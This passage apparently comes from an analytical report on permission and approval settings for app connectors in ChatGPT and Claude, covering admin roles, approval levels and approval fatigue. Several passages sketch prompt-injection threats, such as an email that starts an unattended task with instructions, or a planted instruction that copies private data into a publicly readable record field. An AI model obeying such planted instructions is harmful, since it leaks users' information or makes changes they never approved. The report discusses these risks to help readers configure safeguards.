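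Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex. A company that assigns it to developers has to restrict Codex separately.

### Linear: staff may read issues but not create them

Suppose a company wants its staff to look up issues in Linear through the chat product but to create new ones only in Linear itself. In ChatGPT Enterprise, an administrator would take these steps, provided that the Linear app has action switches:

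1. Open the plugin that contains Linear and enable the app for the roles that need it.
2. Turn on its read actions and turn off its write actions.
3. Allow only new read actions, or no new actions at all.
4. Ask a member of staff to read an issue and then try to create one.

In Claude Team or Enterprise, an owner would do the following:

1. Add Linear to the organisation's connectors, and connect a personal account to it if its tools don't appear.
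2. On the Tools tab, set the read-only tools to "Always allow" and the write and delete tools to "Blocked".
3. Have members sign in to Linear, or authorise it for them through Okta.

An employee can now ask Claude which issues mention the login page, but Claude can't call the tool that creates issues, so she has to open Linear to report a new login bug. With Okta, the owner can also restrict the permissions that Claude requests. If Linear offers a read-only permission and the owner limits Claude to it, Linear would reject a call to create an issue, even if a planted instruction prompted the call and a wrong setting in Claude allowed it.

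If the company later wants engineers to create issues through Claude, the owner has to allow the write tool for the whole organisation and block it in everyone else's custom role. Allowing the tool in the engineers' role while it is blocked for the organisation doesn't work, because the stricter setting applies. This setup requires Enterprise, and anyone without a custom role can also use the tool. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's whitepaper says that Enterprise and Edu administrators can use roles to control reads and writes, but the December help page gives steps only for deciding which roles can use an app, not for giving two roles different actions.

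The ChatGPT settings don't cover every OpenAI product in the same way. Workspace agents, which employees build for repeated tasks, have their own controls, and the agent's builder sets which app actions it can use and when it asks a person. OpenAI doesn't say on the December page whether a builder can turn on an action that the administrator has turned off, so an organisation should test this before relying on the administrator's setting. Controls on custom connectors in ChatGPT also don't directly govern Codex on a developer's computer.

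A tool call has to pass several separate checks before Linear returns or changes anything:

| Check | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Is the connector available? | The administrator has enabled or published it | An owner has added it |
| May this person use it? | A role allows it, in Enterprise and Edu | The role includes it, in Enterprise |
| Is an account connected? | Usually the member's own | The member's own, a shared one, or one authorised through Okta |
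| Is the tool on? | The action switch is on | The tool isn't blocked |
| Does a person have to approve? | Depends on the app's permission setting | Depends on the tool's setting |
| Does the token allow it? | Linear checks the scopes | Linear checks the scopes |
| Does the account allow it? | Linear checks its permissions | Linear checks its permissions |

ChatGPT may also check a tool call against a Lockdown Mode role, content limits or rules about the call's arguments. A call to a custom connector must fit the frozen snapshot, and the live server must accept it.

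A call must pass each check separately. For example, ChatGPT blocks a call to create a Linear issue while that write action is off, even if the employee has approved a Linear permission that includes creating issues. Turning off the action doesn't withdraw the permission, so the token can still create issues if an administrator turns the action back on. When a call fails, OpenAI advises administrators to review the settings separately and not to broaden permissions in the connected service just to make a control available.

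## Approval defaults in the chat products, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, ChatGPT's developer mode asked for confirmation before every action it treated as a write. Since June 2026, ChatGPT has by default asked only before actions it classifies as important or risky, so some changes can go through without a prompt. In ordinary chats, Claude at first asked before both reads and writes, and it now has a separate approval setting for each tool.

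### How ChatGPT stopped asking about every change

In autumn 2025, approval prompts mainly affected people with custom connectors, because OpenAI's own connectors could only search. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI added write actions to its Google and Microsoft apps, so ChatGPT could draft an email or set up a meeting. Two weeks later it updated its Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox apps, adding write actions where the app supported them. After these updates, far more people could get approval prompts in their daily work.

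On 8 June, OpenAI replaced a setting called Action consent with one called App permissions, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). The new setting's options included "Always ask", "Any changes" and "Important actions". The default, "Important actions", let ChatGPT read from apps automatically but made it ask before actions that might have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo.

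Personal accounts got the same choice that month. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* (2026) lists the options as always asking, asking before changes, and asking only before important changes. By July, OpenAI listed a fourth option, "Never ask", for some workspaces and apps.

The "Any changes" option was the closest to developer mode's original rule. OpenAI kept it but chose a looser default, and gave no reason for the choice in either changelog.

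OpenAI's June whitepaper contains both the old approval rule and the new one. In the section on custom connectors, OpenAI writes that write operations are "designed to always require explicit user confirmation", and it later makes a similar promise about external writes in general. But it also writes that administrators can set ChatGPT to ask only before important or sensitive actions, or allow broader use.

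The stricter statements may be left over from the earlier rule. For listed connectors, OpenAI's help pages are the better guide because they are newer and describe each level. The rule for custom connectors is less certain because OpenAI's guide to permissions doesn't mention a separate one for them. For anyone who wants a prompt before every write to a custom server, choosing a level that requires one is safer than relying on the whitepaper.

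### The four levels since September 2026

The September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* has four levels with new names:

- "Always ask": ChatGPT asks before it reads app information or makes changes.
- "Allow read actions": ChatGPT reads without asking but asks before it makes changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions": ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically, and may ask about higher-risk actions or refuse them.
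- "Allow all actions": ChatGPT performs supported actions without further prompts.

"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless a setting for the account, workspace, app or connection overrides it. OpenAI still described it as the default in October. The new levels seem to match the older ones, although OpenAI doesn't say so. The names have mostly changed from describing when ChatGPT would ask to describing what it may do without asking.

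OpenAI doesn't define "low-risk", but it says an action may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples of such actions include sending an email or comment; creating, editing or deleting a file or record; changing security settings; making a purchase; and sharing health or financial information.

Taken literally, this description covers almost every write, because any change in a connected app affects another service. "Allow low-risk actions" would then barely differ from "Allow read actions", and OpenAI would have no reason to offer both. ChatGPT presumably allows some writes, but users can't tell from the examples which ones.

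OpenAI also doesn't explain whether it rates risk with a model, fixed rules or both. This matters for a tool such as `close_ticket`. Closing one ticket is easy to reverse, but the call in the earlier example also contained `"notify_customers": true`, which would have sent messages that nobody could take back. A system that reads the arguments could treat that call differently from one that only closes the ticket, while a system that rates only the tool would have to ask about both or neither.

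### Who can choose a level

People with eligible personal ChatGPT accounts can set a default approval level for the whole account, though the setting may appear only after they install a plugin that includes an app. They can also choose a different level for a single connected account. For example, someone with two Gmail accounts could let ChatGPT read their private one without asking but require it to ask before reading their work one.

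In an organisation's workspace, administrators choose the default approval level and can set a different one for an individual app. OpenAI doesn't describe a way for members to choose a stricter level than their workspace's, so they may be unable to restore approval prompts that an administrator has removed.

OpenAI leaves "Allow all actions" out of the standard menus for whole accounts and workspaces. The option may be available for an individual app or connected account, so people generally have to turn off approval prompts one service at a time. OpenAI notes that existing policies can differ, so some workspaces may be exceptions. The restriction is sensible because someone tired of approving changes to a to-do list can stop those prompts without also letting ChatGPT send email unsupervised.

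### What a click on the prompt can change

ChatGPT's approval prompt is a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The user can decline the action or allow it once, and the card may also offer buttons that affect later calls.

"Always allow" lets supported actions run without repeated prompts. OpenAI offers it only for eligible personal accounts that the user has explicitly connected. It doesn't offer it to members of managed workspaces or for actions that require additional safety review.

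"Allow low-risk actions" also appears as a button, and it may do more than a hurried user expects from its cautious name. Suppose someone has set Gmail to "Always ask", and ChatGPT shows this button before sending an email. Clicking it approves the email, even though OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of a riskier action. It also allows future low-risk actions on that Gmail account without a prompt.

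In developer mode in 2025, a remembered approval ended with the conversation. OpenAI gives no end date for the newer saved permissions. Users can restore the default in the connected account's settings, but they have to remember that they changed it. Restoring the default doesn't disconnect the account or withdraw the access they gave ChatGPT when they signed in.

ChatGPT can start a task when a Gmail or Slack message arrives, even if the user is away. If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. A task that answers customers' emails might therefore wait all night for permission to send the first reply, which gives its owner a good reason to loosen the approval setting. But loosening it is risky for such a task, because a stranger can start the task by sending an email that contains instructions for ChatGPT.

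### Refusals and the Elevated Risk label

ChatGPT can refuse a call even if the user has saved an approval or chosen "Allow all actions". Workspace restrictions, the permissions granted by the outside service and OpenAI's own safety protections still apply. In July, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might block some especially risky actions instead of asking for approval. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of those actions. According to its September guide, the result can depend on which part of the product the user is using.

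A refusal protects people who would have clicked approve without reading. It can also stop an action the user wants, and then they have to do it in the service itself.

OpenAI warns that "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk and directs users to its page on Elevated Risk labels. It introduced these labels on 13 February 2026 for a short list of existing features. The label, a shield with an exclamation mark inside, identifies features with risks, most often prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address.

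The label informs users but doesn't block anything. OpenAI said in February that some users may be comfortable with these risks and should be able to decide whether to use the features, "especially while working with their private data". It plans to remove the label from a feature once it considers that feature's risks sufficiently reduced.

Users could easily miss that the label also affects their legal protection, because OpenAI offers labelled features as early access, outside the standard representations and warranties for its generally available services. If "Allow all actions" carries the label, as OpenAI's wording suggests, users who choose it give up the chance to stop a call and have fewer contractual promises to rely on if the call does damage.

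### Five actions under each ChatGPT level

The table shows how OpenAI's September descriptions apply to five actions. It covers only cases where the app supports the action and no administrator's rule or safety check blocks it. "Undetermined" means the descriptions don't give enough information to determine the result, and "probably" marks an inference from OpenAI's examples.

| Action | Always ask | Allow read actions | Allow low-risk actions (default) | Allow all actions |
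|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a calendar | Asks | Runs | Undetermined; probably runs | Runs |
| Editing a record | Asks | Asks | Undetermined | Runs |
| Sending an email | Asks | Asks | Undetermined; probably asks or refuses | Runs |
| Deleting a file | Asks | Asks | Undetermined; probably asks or refuses | Runs |
| Making a purchase | Asks | Asks | Undetermined; probably asks or refuses | Undetermined; safety checks may still apply |

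ChatGPT can probably read a calendar without asking for approval under the default setting, because OpenAI wrote in June that "Important actions" allowed reads automatically. However, OpenAI didn't repeat this in its September description of "Allow low-risk actions", and a calendar can contain sensitive information such as medical appointments.

Editing a record is the hardest case because the risk depends on the edit. OpenAI includes it among its examples of actions that may need review, but changing a task from "open" to "in progress" is harmless and easy to reverse. If ChatGPT asked for approval even for that, the default would do little to reduce prompts. Yet the same tool may also be able to overwrite a customer's bank details, which is riskier.

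An email reaches another person and usually can't be taken back. A deleted file may be recoverable if the service has a recycle bin, but ChatGPT would need that information. Purchases involve money and often a third party, so they fit OpenAI's description best. Even under "Allow all actions", a purchase may need a separate confirmation, just as asset trades must be confirmed in the financial provider's own step.

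The four "Asks" results in the "Allow read actions" column also depend on ChatGPT recognising a write, and a false `readOnlyHint` label might prevent that. A system that rates risk independently of the label might catch a mislabelled tool, which would be an advantage of the new default.

### Claude's setting for each tool

Claude's approval prompts had an "Allow always" button from the launch of remote connectors in May 2025. By July, users could also change the approval rule in their settings, according to Audiense's *Why am I constantly asked to grant permission?*, a help page for an audience-research connector. By default, Claude asked every time it tried to access a user's report data. Audiense acknowledged that the prompts showed users what Claude was accessing, but told those who found them annoying to switch from "Always ask" to "Always allow".

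According to Audiense, the option could also appear as "Always unsupervised", which was the better name because it made clear what users were giving up. Audiense had an interest in making its connector convenient, but its advice was reasonable for a tool that only fetched reports. It would be much riskier for a tool that sends messages.

By November 2026, organisations could choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Individual users have similar settings with slightly different names. Wheelhouse's *Refreshing your Claude connector to get new tools*, an undated help page from a rental-pricing service, lists "Auto-approve", "Needs approval" and "Off" for tools grouped as read-only or write/delete.

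Anthropic's November help page about connectors doesn't list the default approval settings for individual users. It links to instructions for making Claude ask before each use of a particular tool "in chat and Cowork". (Cowork is Anthropic's agent for longer tasks.) Users would have little need for those instructions if Claude still asked before every call, as it did in July 2025.

Ryze AI, whose connector manages advertising campaigns, tells users to "leave" read-only tools on automatic because "they just run", which suggests that Claude approves these tools automatically by default. It tells users in one sentence to set write and delete tools to "Needs approval" and in another to keep them there, so it isn't clear whether Claude asks about those tools by default.

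Claude's current default is most likely to read without asking and to ask before changing something. But Anthropic's page confirms neither behavior, and one company's advice is weak evidence. The page also doesn't give a separate default for Cowork. It is safer to check the level beside each write tool in the connector settings before relying on an approval prompt, especially in Cowork, where users may not watch every step.

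Claude has another setting, "Auto", that lets Claude decide which connectors to load into a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Manage Claude's tool access* (2026). This saves space for people with many connectors. The setting doesn't determine whether Claude has to ask before using a connector, though users could mistake it for automatic approval.

### When Claude brings in an app unasked

Claude can also use a connected app that the user hasn't mentioned. Anthropic announced this in *New connectors in Claude for everyday life*, along with connectors for services such as Instacart, Uber and Booking.com. If someone who has connected AllTrails asks about a weekend hike, Claude can search the app for nearby trails. If several connected apps could help, Claude shows them and lets the user choose.

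In its announcement, Anthropic writes that Claude is "designed to check with you first" before it books, buys or reserves something. Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps* states more firmly that "Claude doesn't transact on its own" and that users confirm the details in apps with a booking or purchase flow.

These promises would be strongest if the confirmation happened in the outside service's checkout, because the model couldn't skip it there. If the confirmation depends on Claude asking the user, a mistake or a planted instruction could lead it to go ahead without confirmation. Anthropic doesn't explain which method each app uses.

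The user's confirmation also comes fairly late, when Claude may already have made changes in the service. In Anthropic's example, someone asks for help with a dinner, Claude starts to fill an Instacart cart, and the user confirms the purchase. Anthropic doesn't describe a different approval level for apps that Claude brings in by itself, so the usual tool settings presumably apply to changes such as adding groceries.

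Users also have less control over what information leaves the conversation. Claude can draw on memory, so in Anthropic's example, if someone once mentioned having a dog, it may search AllTrails for dog-friendly trails. Anthropic says the app can't see the user's other conversations, but a detail from one can still reach the app as part of a search. That detail could be much more private than owning a dog, such as a health problem that limits how far the person can walk.

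To prevent this, users can turn an app off for one conversation or disconnect it entirely, but they have to remember to do so before Claude uses it.

### Approvals for personal connectors in Slack

Anthropic uses a more detailed approval process when Claude works in a shared Slack channel. According to the December 2026 version of its public beta documentation, Claude asks before it starts using someone's personal connectors there. Only that person can see the prompt.

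Suppose the employee asks Claude in a channel to find a free half-hour in her calendar. If she chooses "Allow with review", Claude reads the calendar and shows her the proposed time before posting it. If she chooses "Allow", an automatic check holds the answer for her review if it finds sensitive content such as passwords, salaries, medical details or unannounced plans.

The user can save either choice for future requests. Anthropic calls the check "a screen, not a guarantee" and warns that it doesn't test whether other people in the channel have the same access as the user. Anthropic recommends reviewing every result on sensitive topics, and administrators on Enterprise plans can require this.

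This process addresses a problem that most tool prompts miss. Reading a calendar is harmless while only its owner sees the result, but posting the result to a channel of 200 colleagues could reveal an appointment with a divorce lawyer. Users who review the result can see exactly what will be posted, which they would have to guess if they approved the read beforehand.

### Users' complaints about repeated prompts

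In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complains about having to approve every change to a Notion page's properties. The user often asks ChatGPT to update the status, time estimates and other details of planned work, and approves every update.

The user wants to keep some prompts. In the post, they suggest always allowing one specific action, trusting selected Notion pages or databases, allowing bulk updates for the next 30 minutes, or asking only before destructive actions. They also ask OpenAI to make the setting opt-in, visible and easy to reverse.

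OpenAI's risk-based level addresses much of this complaint, although there is no evidence that the post influenced it. But "Allow low-risk actions" is the default rather than an opt-in, and it lacks the clear boundaries the user proposed. Permission to edit one project's pages for 30 minutes would expire automatically and leave every other page protected. The low-risk setting is broader, stays in place, and depends on how ChatGPT rates each change.

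TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* makes a similar complaint about ChatGPT's agent for longer tasks, which it says asked for permission "to an almost irritating level" before it created files or opened apps. That complaint concerned control of a computer, where OpenAI also offers automatic review of requests. OpenAI's *Permission modes* warns that this review "can make mistakes".

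### Are fewer prompts safer?

The best argument for asking users for approval less often is that it may reduce the approval fatigue described earlier, so that they read the remaining prompts more carefully. But users can't stop a harmful action that runs without a prompt.

The new rule is safer only if ChatGPT flags enough of the harmful changes. Suppose users who see a prompt for every change stop 50% of harmful ones, while users who see fewer prompts pay more attention and stop 80% of the harmful changes they see. If ChatGPT flags 90% of harmful changes, users stop 72% of them overall. If it flags only 50%, they stop 40%, and the old rule was safer. With these invented numbers, ChatGPT has to flag 62.5% of harmful changes to match the old rule.

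Refusing harmful actions could protect users better than flagging them, because a refusal doesn't depend on the user's attention. But OpenAI doesn't publish how many harmful actions ChatGPT flags or refuses, so outsiders can't tell how much it relies on each.

OpenAI's examples cover the most obvious attacks, including emailing private information to a stranger, as in the calendar demonstration, and posting it in a comment on a ticket. A less obvious planted instruction could tell ChatGPT to copy the information into an ordinary field of a record that outsiders can read. ChatGPT might treat this as a small, reversible edit, but changing the field back wouldn't undo the disclosure to an outsider who had already read it.

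Small actions can also do damage when repeated many times. A team could need days to reverse status changes to 400 tasks, for example. A person asked to approve each change would probably notice something was wrong by the tenth prompt. Under the low-risk default there may be no prompts, and OpenAI doesn't mention a limit on how many low-risk actions can run in a row.

Claude's settings avoid some of this uncertainty, because a person who sets `create_event` to "Needs approval" knows that Claude will ask before using it. But setting each tool separately takes work, and most people will leave nearly all the settings unchanged. A fixed setting also applies equally to an event that only the user sees and one that sends invitations to 50 customers.

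OpenAI's default is reasonable for routine work in reviewed connectors, where asking for approval of every status change would mostly teach people to approve prompts without reading them. It is harder to justify for custom connectors, because ChatGPT has less information about what their tools do and a malicious operator can give them harmless-looking names and descriptions. ChatGPT should ask before every write through a custom connector until the user chooses otherwise.

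OpenAI could also make the default easier to judge without giving up its flexibility. ChatGPT could show which of an app's actions it normally treats as low-risk and keep a list of the changes it approved automatically. The Notion user could then check that status updates run without a prompt but deletions require one, and see afterwards whether ChatGPT had changed the wrong pages.
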